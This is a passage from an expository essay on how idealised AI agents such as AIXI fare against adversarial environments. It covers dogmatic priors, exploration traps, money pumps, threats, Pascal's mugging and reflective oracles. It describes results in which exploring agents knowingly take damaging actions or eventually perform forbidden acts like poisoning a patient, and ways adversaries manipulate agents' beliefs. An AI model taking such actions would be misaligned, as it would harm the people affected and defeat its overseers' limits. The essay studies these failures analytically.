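An environment could still have the same effect as the bad prior if its observations could lead an AIXI with a sensible prior to the same belief. A probability of hell well below 99 per cent can be enough. Let $v$ be the value of staying with $\pi$ and $p$ the probability that departing leads to hell. Departing is worth at most $1-p$, so AIXI stays whenever $p$ is greater than $1-v$. For example, if staying is worth 0.5, AIXI stays if it thinks hell is more likely than not.

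But observations can't simply build up this belief. For every hypothesis in which departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, there is another that predicts the same history but makes departing harmless. While the agent follows $\pi$, nothing it sees can change the odds between them, which depend only on the lengths of the two programs. If the harmless program is one bit longer, the hell hypothesis is twice as likely. To reach the dogmatic prior's 99 per cent, the harmless program would have to be about 7 bits longer.

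The adversary can, however, choose a history whose shortest explanation contains the threat. Suppose the agent gets no reward for 1 step after it first departs from $\pi$, then for 2 steps after the second time, and then for 4, 8, 16 and 32. "Penalties double" is a shorter program in most languages than "penalties double five times and then stop". The doubling rule predicts a seventh penalty of 64 steps, which with $\gamma = 0.9$ would cover 99.9 per cent of the total discount weight. If following $\pi$ gives a reward of 0.5 per step and AIXI gives the doubling rule a probability slightly above one half, it won't depart again. The adversary can then abolish the penalties and give a reward of 1 for the next departure without AIXI ever finding out. If AIXI stops departing after four penalties instead of six, the adversary succeeds sooner.

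This example depends on the programming language, since the doubling rule might be the longer program in a strange one. Laurent Orseau's proof that AIXI can go wrong in this way holds regardless of the language.

### How AIXI stops exploring

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class, the gap between the best possible value and its own value shrinks to zero:

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

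Hutter conjectured that AIXI is at least weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this for AIXI with any universal prior. Leike presents the proof using an environment $\mu$ in which the agent can stay or explore. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Exploring at step $t$ starts a period without reward that lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the discount weight is left. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that explores at step 100 gets no reward for 44 steps.

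Suppose AIXI never stopped exploring. Whenever it explored at some step $t$, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimates at these steps would also approach zero. But AIXI gives $\mu$ some weight from the start, say 1 in 1,000, and the weight never falls below that because $\mu$'s predictions are always correct. Staying forever is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, so AIXI can always expect at least 1/2,000 from staying. Because AIXI maximises expected value, its estimate can't drop below 1/2,000, which contradicts the estimates approaching zero. AIXI must therefore stop exploring after some step $t_0$.

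The adversary uses an environment that is identical to $\mu$ up to $t_0$ and afterwards gives an agent that explores a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same things it saw in $\mu$, so it doesn't explore, and from then on its value is 1/2 below the best possible. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

This environment has no trap, unlike the heaven and hell environment. AIXI could correct its mistake at any step by exploring, but it repeats the mistake at every step. The environment is computable even if nobody can work out $t_0$, as with the trap at AIXI's first action.

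### Can any agent do better?

Tor Lattimore and Hutter prove in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that no agent, whether or not it maximises expected reward, is asymptotically optimal in the strict sense if the discounting is computable. Their argument again uses two environments. In $\mu$, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, an agent about to play "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36 instead of the optimal 0.5, so an agent whose value approaches the optimum in $\mu$ must eventually stop playing three in a row. The second environment differs from $\mu$ only after that point, when it pays 1 for the third and every later "down" in a row. An agent that played only "down" from then on would have a value of 0.81, but this agent never discovers the reward, and its value stays at 0.5 or less.

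Leike points out that this proof covers only deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can explore with a probability that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. The expected loss from exploring then tends to zero, and there is no last exploration for the adversary to wait for. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes such an agent, called Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The paper proves that Inq meets the strict requirement in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that carry nearly all of the discount weight. The paper left open whether any agent can do the same with an unbounded horizon.

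Lattimore and Hutter's weaker requirement concerns only the average gap, so it allows infinitely many bad mistakes if they become rare enough. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no deterministic agent with a computable policy meets even this requirement. The adversary gives a reward of 1 for whichever action the policy doesn't choose, much as Legg's sequence is built to differ from a predictor's predictions.

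Far-sighted agents also have difficulty exploring. If the discount is $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, then at step 1,000 half of the remaining weight falls after about step 2,000, and at step 2,000 half falls after about step 4,000. To find out whether an unfamiliar course of action is worthwhile, the agent has to try it for about as long as it has already lived. If it does this repeatedly, exploration takes up a fixed share of its life and its average never recovers, but if it stops, the adversary changes the environment.

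With geometric discounting, an incomputable agent does succeed. Lattimore and Hutter list all the deterministic computable environments, and their agent acts as if it were in the first one on the list that fits its history. At step $n$, with probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts about $\log n$ steps, in which it chooses every action by tossing a coin. It starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps. It never stops starting new bursts, and each gives it another chance to find a sequence of actions that shows its current model is wrong.

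### Agents that keep exploring

Lattimore later built exploration into AIXI. His agent, BayesExp, calculates how much it could expect to learn over the next horizon if it only sought information. If the amount is above a threshold that falls with time, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. BayesExp meets the weaker requirement if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. This holds in any language, so a dogmatic prior can't hold it back forever.

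Leike and Hutter observe that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. The agent itself expects such an action to earn less reward than an available alternative. Unless we count learning among BayesExp's values, it therefore acts against them by its own judgment, which AIXI never does.

Thompson sampling explores less deliberately. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs. It follows the best policy for that environment over one horizon, then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. The agent still doesn't meet the strict requirement, because it must follow a bad draw until the horizon ends. In one of his examples with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses 0.045 this way infinitely often.

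Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when nothing is dangerous. Another of Leike's examples has 101 levers. The first gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ pulls the first lever every time, so over 100 steps it gets 1 less reward than an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, so it gets about 50 less.

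In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested small versions of these agents on a grid of 100 squares with a single source of reward. In 50 runs, Thompson sampling never found the reward before step 50, while a Bayesian agent found it much sooner. Two agents built to seek out unpredictable observations fixated on a source of random noise and stopped exploring, but an agent that sought information about the environment explored normally. An adversary could presumably use random noise to disable agents that seek unpredictable observations.

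### The price of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), prove that an asymptotically optimal agent, in either the strict or the weak sense, must try everything infinitely often. It follows that every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. They call an agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, though they admit the word doesn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself.

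The theorem assumes that the agent is not in "heaven". If its operators promised it nearly the maximum reward forever and it could recognise this, it could safely stop exploring, although that would effectively freeze its policy. Even without this assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time end up destroyed or incapacitated.

The argument also works for events other than destruction, such as the agent pressing a red button or poisoning a patient. An agent of this kind will eventually do what its values forbid unless it loses the ability to. The adversary only has to keep the forbidden action available and wait, without hiding anything or knowing the agent's policy.

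Leike had stated the dilemma four years earlier, in a wording he credits to Toby Ord: an agent in an environment with traps either gets caught or is not asymptotically optimal. A trap might contain treasure, so an asymptotically optimal agent has to look inside.

An example with a single door shows why neither habit is safe. Suppose staying outside gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, and going through the door gives either 1 forever (heaven) or 0 forever (hell). The two environments look alike until the agent opens the door. Let $D$ be the share of the discount weight that the agent expects to spend behind the door. Its value is $(1+D)/2$ in heaven and $(1-D)/2$ in hell. Compared with the best policy for each environment, it falls short by $(1-D)/2$ in heaven and $D/2$ in hell. These shortfalls add up to 1/2, so the larger is at least 1/4 whatever the agent does. A cautious agent that never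 opens the door has $D = 0$ and falls short by 1/2 in heaven, while a curious one that opens it at once has $D = 1$ and falls short by 1/2 in hell.

### Training, better priors and second chances

Designers could have an operator explore on the agent's behalf during a training phase, choosing the actions while the agent observes the results. The operator has to pull the other lever only once. The threatening environment $\nu$ predicts a reward of 0, so when the agent sees a reward of 1, the weight of $\nu$ drops from 0.990 to zero.

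Training can't correct a slightly different prior, in which $\nu$ permits departures from $\pi$ for the first 10,000 steps and punishes them only afterwards. If training ends at step 10,000, it provides no evidence against this version, and AIXI becomes dogmatic as soon as the operator leaves. Longer training rules out more of these hypotheses, but there is always another in which the punishment starts later. Leike explains why the agent can't decide for itself when it has explored enough. A Bayesian agent that has watched a sufficiently thorough explorer will choose well from then on, but to know when it has reached that point, it would have to compare its value with the best possible value in the true environment, which it doesn't know. The operator also has to know which actions not to try, because if pulling the other lever really did lead to hell, the training itself would send the agent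 there.

A better prior would remove absurd threats without any training. It is also hard to see what besides the prior could determine how much an agent should explore. Suppose an experiment would decide between two theories of physics but would destroy the world if one of them is true. Whether to run it has to depend on how likely that theory is, unless we consider only the worst case and ignore probabilities. Exploration also depended on the prior in Aslanides's grid. An agent whose model allowed for only one source of reward stopped searching once it found that source, while an agent that thought every square quite likely to hold a source kept searching and earned less.

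Nobody has said precisely what makes a prior good enough. Even a good prior protects AIXI less well from adversaries than from accidents, because any deterministic AIXI still has a first action, and an adversary can design an environment where that action leads to a hell.

The remaining possibility is to restrict the environment. Leike calls an environment recoverable if mistakes become easy to repair. More exactly, if one agent follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$ and then switches to the best one, and another follows the best policy throughout, the difference between their values from step $t$ on must shrink to zero as $t$ grows. Under this condition, and with suitable discounting, an agent whose expected gap from the optimal value vanishes, such as Thompson sampling, also has regret that grows more slowly than time, so its average loss per step approaches zero.

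The condition is demanding. If a mistake takes 20 steps without reward to undo and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses 88 per cent of its value no matter when the mistake happens. This loss shrinks over time only if the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, so that 20 steps matter less. The two buttons are not recoverable however patient the agent is, because the medicine cannot be replaced.

### Asking an adviser

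An agent could also explore with help. In what Vanessa Kosoy calls delegative reinforcement learning, the agent may hand any decision to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. Suppose the adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap and, in every situation, has an independent 90% chance each time of taking the best action. The agent then knows that any action the adviser takes is safe. If the adviser handles the same situation three times and never takes a particular action, the agent can rule that action out, because the chance of the adviser missing the best action all three times is only 1 in 1,000.

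At the door, the agent lets the adviser choose for the first three steps. If hell is behind the door, the adviser never opens it, and the agent stays outside and loses nothing. If heaven is behind it, the adviser will almost certainly open it at the first or second step, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent's expected shortfall is less than 0.006. Without the adviser, no policy could keep the larger of the two shortfalls below 0.25. That bound doesn't apply here because the adviser behaves differently in the two environments, so they no longer look alike to the agent.

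The curiosity theorem also doesn't apply to this agent, because it no longer tries everything. The agent is not asymptotically optimal in environments where the adviser is wrong, and an adversary who may choose any environment can choose one of those. If the adviser avoids the door to heaven and walks through the door to hell, the agent will do the same. An honest adviser who can't see what is behind the door doesn't meet the conditions either, and the agent is then relying on the adviser's guess.

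## Offers and threats

A reliable adviser helps an agent that lacks a fact, but is less useful against an adversary that hides nothing, like the guard who confronted Sophie. Such an adversary truthfully tells the agent the consequences of each choice, and attaches a reward or penalty to the choices it wants to influence.

### Cyclic preferences

Suppose an agent drinks coffee and can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar. To keep its sugar intake down, it prefers a cup with one lump (A) to a cup with two (B), and B to a cup with three (C). But it can taste the difference between A and C, and there it prefers the sweeter cup, C. Its preferences therefore form a cycle. The example comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which examines how a trader can profit from preferences like these.

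The agent starts with A and will pay 1 for any swap to a cup it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging 1 each time. The agent accepts all three offers. It now holds A again but is 3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the offers.

Each swap gave the agent something it preferred to what it had. But if it knew all three offers in advance, accepting them was a violation by its own preferences alone, because it prefers A to A with 3 less and could have kept A by refusing to trade. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole arrangement beforehand, since losing to someone who knows more isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. The agent at the two buttons lost to someone who knew more, which is more excusable.

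The coffee drinker, unlike an expected-utility maximiser, has no best option. If someone put all three cups in front of it, it would prefer another cup to whichever one it took.

An agent that reasons backwards from the last offer would accept the first of the three swaps and refuse the second, whereas the usual reply is that an agent that plans ahead can see where the swaps lead and refuse the first. If the agent held B, it would pay 1 for A, so accepting the second offer would leave it with A and 3 poorer. It would rather keep C, a cup that it really does prefer to A and for which it has paid only 1. If the trader had planned four swaps, with a refusal ending the trade, the same reasoning would have made the agent refuse the first and keep all its money.

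A trader can still exploit an agent with this foresight by charging at the start. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the agent can pay 1 to keep A and end the trading. If it doesn't pay, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that, to swap A for C at no charge. The agent prefers C to A, so it would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. It prefers keeping A and losing 1 to ending up with B, so it pays, although refusing all three offers would have left it with A for free. In a longer version, an agent pays more than \$1,000,000 if its preferences don't change when a little money is added to every option.

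Earlier money pumps against agents with foresight depended on the assumption that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, call this assumption implausible. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't need it, because the rational first choice ends the trading, and the agent has to trust itself only if it hasn't yet chosen irrationally.

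Whether paying the 1 is itself a violation is less clear. Paying is the agent's best choice at that moment, given what it expects to do later, and Gustafsson agrees that it seems rational. He blames the cyclic preferences, which are the reason the agent can't count on itself to refuse three times. An agent that could decide on three refusals and stick to them would keep both A and its money. Gustafsson rejects this "resolute" approach on the basis of decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

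Another defence is to redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps the agent prefers A with 1 less to B in general, but prefers B to "A with 1 less when I could have had A for nothing". It would then refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that if we allow any redescription, no sequence of choices can count as irrational.

### What coherence protects against

An agent is coherent, in the sense of expected utility theory, if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. No trader can get such an agent to pay for three swaps that lead back to A. The agent pays for a swap only if doing so raises its utility, so it would have to end up better off than it started, but it would have A with 3 less, which is worse than A.

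The theory rests on four axioms, and Gustafsson offers money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. The fourth axiom, continuity, rules out an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some outcome, however small. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls this agent only "quasi-exploitable", because it is not certain to lose.

Bales argues that coherent preferences protect an agent less than they seem to. People who take advantage of others rarely do it by exploiting cyclic preferences. Fraudsters use false information, and powerful states extract concessions by threatening to invade. Victims with coherent preferences would be just as vulnerable to both.

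Incoherent agents can also do well. Suppose three directors decide by majority vote. Alice ranks Z first, then X, then Y. Bob ranks X first, then Y, then Z, and Carol ranks Y first, then Z, then X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although none of its members has cyclic preferences. Bales suggests that boards like this survive because the cycle does them little harm in practice or voting has other benefits. To exploit them, an outsider would have to know their preferences and be able to supply the goods. An adversary who has read the agent's policy and chooses its environment can do both.

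### Threats and policies of refusal

Suppose someone demands that the agent press a red button, which will destroy medicine that ten patients need to survive. If the agent refuses, the threatener will destroy the medicine of a hundred others. If each death counts as a loss of 1, complying leads to a loss of 10 and refusing leads to a loss of 100.

An agent that decides case by case and counts only deaths will comply. Once the threatener has made the threat, ten deaths is the best outcome available, so pressing the button is neither an outcome violation nor a violation by the agent's own lights. But the agent would also press a button that killed 99 people. If the threatener repeats the original demand every day for 20 days, the agent kills 200 patients, because complying minimizes deaths each time.

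A second agent has a policy of refusing every threat, and everyone knows it. The first kind of threatener to consider responds to incentives, gaining 5 whenever someone complies and losing 1 for each threat it makes. It nets 4 by threatening the case-by-case agent but loses at least 1 by threatening the refuser, so it leaves the refuser alone and no patients die.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* applies similar reasoning to how we judge people who give in to threats. Excusing them easily makes giving in more reasonable, but threats work less well against a victim known not to give in. The entry adds that the weather, unlike a person making threats, doesn't respond to such incentives.

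Some threateners will punish a refusal whether or not it pays. The refuser then loses 100 lives, where the case-by-case agent would lose 10. But the refuser still hasn't pressed the button, so if its only value is a rule against pressing red buttons, it has kept to that value and the adversary has failed. If it ranks outcomes by the number of deaths, the refusal is an outcome violation, since pressing the button would have saved 90 lives.

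If an agent counts deaths and knows the punishment is coming, refusing also violates its own values, at least if we judge the refusal separately from the policy. Under decision-tree separability, the agent ought to press the button, because the threats its policy has prevented elsewhere don't change which outcomes it can still reach. A defender of the policy has to reject decision-tree separability, as a defender of the resolute coffee drinker does.

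Which agent does better depends on the threateners it meets. Let $r$ be the share who punish every refusal even when doing so hurts them, and suppose the rest threaten only agents that give in. The case-by-case agent loses 10 per encounter and the refuser loses $100r$ on average, so refusing is better when $r$ is below one tenth. An adversary who wants to hurt a known refuser can set $r$ to 1.

The policy of refusing deters only threateners who know about it beforehand, either from the agent's reputation or by predicting its choice. If they have to find out by trying, the agent can lose a lot even against threateners who respond to incentives. If a threatener punishes three refusals before giving up, the refuser loses 300, as much as an agent that gives in would lose over 30 threats.

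Threats also have to be believable. If punishing would leave the threatener worse off and bring no later benefit, a threatener who decides case by case won't do it, and an agent that knows this can safely refuse. A threatener who punishes anyway has in effect adopted a policy too.

### Telling threats from offers

An agent that refuses threats but accepts good offers needs to tell them apart. "I will do this if and only if you do that" can describe a robbery or an ordinary sale. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick classed a proposal as a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, and as an offer if it would not.

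Nozick's example of a slave owner shows how hard it can be to choose a baseline for telling offers from threats. The owner beats a slave regularly, and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. According to a course handout, *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed asking what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. By that test the slave owner is making a threat, because without him there would be no beatings.

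An adversary can exploit the choice of baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from David Zimmerman in which an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance. The employer has been preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. An agent that accepts every proposal that improves on its present position will take the job without noticing that it has given in.

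An agent that refuses to give in to threats also has to distinguish them from warnings. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout from the same course, discusses an employer who announces that his business will close if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and has committed to closing only to discourage the vote. He is warning them if he would prefer to close if they unionized and only wants them to know. The workers can't deter the closure in the second case by being stubborn, so an agent that treats warnings as threats is harmed by its policy and gains nothing from it.

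### Does a coerced agent act against its values?

The case-by-case agent pressed the red button because it preferred ten deaths to a hundred, but it would never have done so without the threat. Philosophers disagree about whether acts like this are coerced and about what coercion does to the agent.

On Nozick's account, somewhat simplified, a person is coerced into not doing something if someone who wants to prevent it credibly threatens to make it less attractive, and the person refrains partly to avoid the threatened consequence. The victim needn't panic or reason badly. Somebody who calmly hands over a wallet to avoid a beating has been coerced, even though handing it over was sensible. But anyone who defies a threat has not been coerced, even if the threatener then carries out a terrible punishment.

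Frankfurt set a higher standard for coercion. According to the handout on his essay, he called the wallet case duress. The victim judges that giving in is the most reasonable thing to do, chooses to do it, and remains responsible for that choice. Coercion requires a motive that the victim can't control and would prefer not to be moved by. For example, a person might be so terrified of bees that the threat of a single sting makes him do something he considers worse than being stung. Frankfurt thought offers could coerce in the same way. A man who wishes he didn't care about fame might be unable to turn it down.

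Frankfurt's distinction is the more useful one here because it depends on whether the agent acts against its own judgement. The man with the terror of bees does, but the person who hands over the wallet does not, because they prefer safety to money and can no longer keep both. An expected-utility maximiser may spend its whole existence under duress, but it can never be coerced in Frankfurt's sense because it always does what it judges best.

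Others think Frankfurt's view leaves something out. Serena Olsaretti, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. Michael Garnett argues that being subject to another person's will is bad for someone whether or not the coercion is wrongful. Both views explain why the wallet's owner has a complaint, without requiring that handing over the wallet went against the owner's preferences.

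Frankfurt also denied that the source of the pressure matters. He imagined a man at a fork in the road who will face an avalanche if he goes left, either because a person on the hillside threatens to start one or because the snow is unstable. Frankfurt held that the man who goes right is equally free in both cases. That may be true, but a reputation for going left anyway might deter the person from making the threat, while it wouldn't make the snow any more stable.

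### Pascal's mugging

Threats and offers usually work only if the agent finds them believable. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes an offer that works on someone who is almost certain it is a lie. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days of life with no upper limit, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he would use them to keep any promise he made. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion ($10^{-16}$). The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion ($10^{18}$) happy days. Pascal can expect to gain 100 happy days from the promise and lose only one by giving up the money, so he hands over his wallet.

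Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to assign the same probability to every promise, however large. When the mugger offered him money earlier in the conversation, Pascal resisted because he thought larger sums were less likely to arrive. If his probability of receiving $N$ happy days never exceeded $1/N$, no promise could be worth more to him than the wallet.

A universal mixture like AIXI's doesn't have this protection. A short program can specify an enormous number, such as $10^{10^{10}}$, so the weight the mixture gives a promise can fall much more slowly than the promised amount grows. If an agent's utility is unbounded, the expected value of an action may then be undefined. AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards lie between 0 and 1.

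Pascal could reply that some other power might reward him just as generously for refusing. But this works only if the two possibilities cancel almost exactly. With $10^{18}$ days at stake, a difference of more than $10^{-18}$ between their probabilities (1 per cent of Pascal's original figure) outweighs the value of the wallet. Bales considers a similar offer of infinite value for £100, and replies that the agent should ask whether paying a possible liar is the best way to pursue infinite value, which it probably isn't. The agent may then keep the £100 from the mugger, but could still spend it on some other remote chance.

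Pascal's preferences can be coherent, and the mugger isn't money-pumping him, because his loss is almost certain but not guaranteed. The mugger can come back every night, and if broken promises make Pascal more sceptical, the mugger can promise more. By Pascal's own preferences, keeping the wallet would be the violation. But if the mugger is lying, handing it over is an outcome violation every time.

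In another version, the mugger threatens to torture simulated people unless Pascal pays. A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, argues that this version disappears if the agent commits to ignoring blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. Bostrom's version remains because it is an offer. The post overestimates how well this policy handles the threat. When refusing meant losing 100 and complying meant losing 10, the policy was better if fewer than one in ten threateners punished the agent despite the policy. If the stakes are $10^{18}$ and 1, it is better only if fewer than one in $10^{18}$ would do so, and Pascal isn't that sure of anything the mugger might do.

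Bounding the utility function limits what a mugger can promise. Suppose Pascal values $n$ happy days at

$$u(n) = \frac{n}{n + 1{,}000{,}000},$$

which gets closer to 1 as $n$ grows but never reaches it. If he starts with none, the day he gives up is worth about one millionth. At a probability of $10^{-16}$, even the largest promise has an expected value below $10^{-16}$, which is 10 billion times less than the wallet is worth. He keeps the wallet. But someone he believed with a probability of one in 100,000 could still take it by promising enough, so the bound only sets a minimum for how credible the mugger has to be.

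The bound also makes Pascal value each extra happy day less the more he has. After nine million happy days, one more is worth only a hundredth as much to him as the first. An agent that valued patients' lives this way would sacrifice less to save a hundred people once it had saved millions.

Pascal could instead keep his unbounded utility function and ignore any probability below one in a million. An adversary could then expose him to ten million separate one-in-two-million risks of death. If he considered them one at a time, he would ignore them all, and his chance of dying would be over 99 per cent.

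## Environments that predict or alter the agent

The adversaries so far, including Pascal's mugger, could not overwrite the agent's policy, because in the dualistic model the environment affects the agent only through observations and rewards. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating him.

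When the agent is part of the world, other parts of the world may run a copy of its program, read its current beliefs, or change its code.

### An environment that runs the agent

Suppose the agent names heads or tails, and an opponent then lays down a coin. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it named the side that is showing and 0 if it didn't. The opponent runs a copy of the agent on the history so far and shows the side the copy didn't name. A deterministic agent loses every round, just as Legg's predictor was wrong about every digit. The environment is fair, because a policy that always named the opposite side from this agent would win.

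If the agent is AIXI, no program can play the opponent. Such a program would make AIXI's choice after any history computable from the side of the coin it laid down, but AIXI's choices are not computable. AIXI's mixture contains only computable environments, so this one is not in it. (The heaven-and-hell trap was computable because it contained only one of AIXI's actions.) AIXI's learning guarantees assume that the true environment is in the mixture, so they don't apply here.

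AIXI could still predict its losses. The rule "the coin always differs from what I name" is a very short program, and it fits everything AIXI will ever see in this game. But the rule implies that naming the other side would also lose, which is false. AIXI can't discover the error, because the opponent has already accounted for any change of mind.

Adding the opponent to the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that plans well against the larger set of environments is usually harder to compute than any of them. An opponent that runs this new agent is then outside the set again. If both players reason by running each other, neither ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Vizzini in *The Princess Bride*, who tries to work out which cup is poisoned by reasoning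 about what his opponent thinks he thinks.

Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game they know learn to predict one another if each gives some positive probability to the others' actual policies. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The problem is to find a large set of policies that includes the best policies for players who believe the others' policies come from that set.

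It is easy to find a small set of policies that contains the best policy for a player who expects an opponent from that set. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where in each round a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The set consists of the policies that cooperate until some step $t$, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that the set loses this property if "copy the opponent's last move" is added to it.

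### Reflective oracles

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the problem for a very large set by giving every program access to a *reflective oracle*. A program can query the oracle about whether some program $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. $T$ may also query the oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about programs whose outputs depend on its answers.

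The obvious way to try to break such an oracle is to write a program that queries whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Suppose the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is below one half, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes, which would make $q$ 1. If $q$ is above one half, the oracle must always answer no, which would make $q$ 0. The only consistent value is one half, so the oracle's answer and the program's output are both random.

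Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. If a program might never produce an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one output or another. They prove that a Bayes-optimal agent for this set can also be computed with the oracle, so an environment containing such agents is in the set. They also show that an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle. The program's answers converge to the correct ones, but nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

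At the coin table, the opponent can now ask the oracle which side the agent is more likely to name, but it can't learn the result of the agent's random choice. It knows as much as the adversary who knew a randomising agent's probabilities. If both players know the game and care mainly about the next round, they approach choosing each side with equal probability, and the agent wins half the rounds instead of none.

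Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2016 paper did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In any computable game that the players know and repeat forever, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over this set eventually play almost as they would in a near-equilibrium. Earlier impossibility results had suggested that this couldn't happen. One relies on adding a small random amount to each reward. A rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value, which they almost never are after such a disturbance. Wyeth and colleagues' set of hypotheses doesn't allow arbitrary disturbances like this, and the oracle can assign missing probability so that the values are exactly equal.

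Players who don't know what game they are playing can get stuck with poor policies. Leike and colleagues give the example of two Bayesian agents playing the coin game. The first wins when the two choices match and repeats heads, heads, tails. The second wins when they differ and always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, though either could win every round by changing its policy. With dogmatic priors, both continue like this forever, even though their priors contain a grain of truth. If all the players use Thompson sampling instead, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1, even if they don't know at first that the others exist.

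According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), reflective oracles let us reason about agents in the same way as other parts of the environment, but models of agents based on them still have major limitations. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computation the serious limitation.

### A predictor that reads the agent's beliefs

The claim that a maximiser never acts against its values by its own judgment assumed that it can evaluate each option before it chooses. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) constructs a problem in which this assumption fails. Hoang divides the agent into Emma, who forms beliefs, and Dan, who chooses. Emma is a Bayesian who must give every option some positive probability of being Dan's choice, because the expected reward if Dan takes an option is undefined when that option has zero probability.

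There are $n$ closed boxes. Emma is convinced that a predictor, Omega, shares her data and her prior and can therefore calculate the probability she gives to Dan's opening each box. Omega puts a reward of 1 in the first box whose probability is at most $1/n$ and leaves the others empty. There must be such a box, since $n$ probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be greater than $1/n$. Emma can do the same calculation, so she knows which box holds the reward. But she also thinks that Dan will open it with probability at most $1/n$, so

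$$P(\text{Dan chooses badly}) \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Suppose Emma gives three boxes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reward is in the second box, and she expects Dan to choose badly with probability 0.7.

The bound is the same as for $k$ buttons that look alike. In that case the agent didn't know which button was safe, but here Emma knows exactly what Dan should do and expects him to do something else. Making Dan more obedient doesn't help, because if Emma were nearly certain that he would open the box with the reward, that box would have a probability above $1/n$ and Omega would have put the reward elsewhere. Dan can still win if Emma is wrong about him, for example by opening the second box, but the agent can't both choose well reliably and know that it does.

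AIXI escapes this theorem because of how Hutter defined its environments. If $R$ is the reward and $P[X]$ is the probability AIXI gives to its own choice of action $X$, the definition guarantees that

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid X \wedge P[X]=p] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid X \wedge P[X]=q]$$

for any $p$ and $q$, so AIXI's uncertainty about its own choice makes no difference. Hoang notes that critics find this unrealistic for an agent that is part of its environment, because something else in that environment could analyse it. AIXI's escape also doesn't get it out of heaven and hell.

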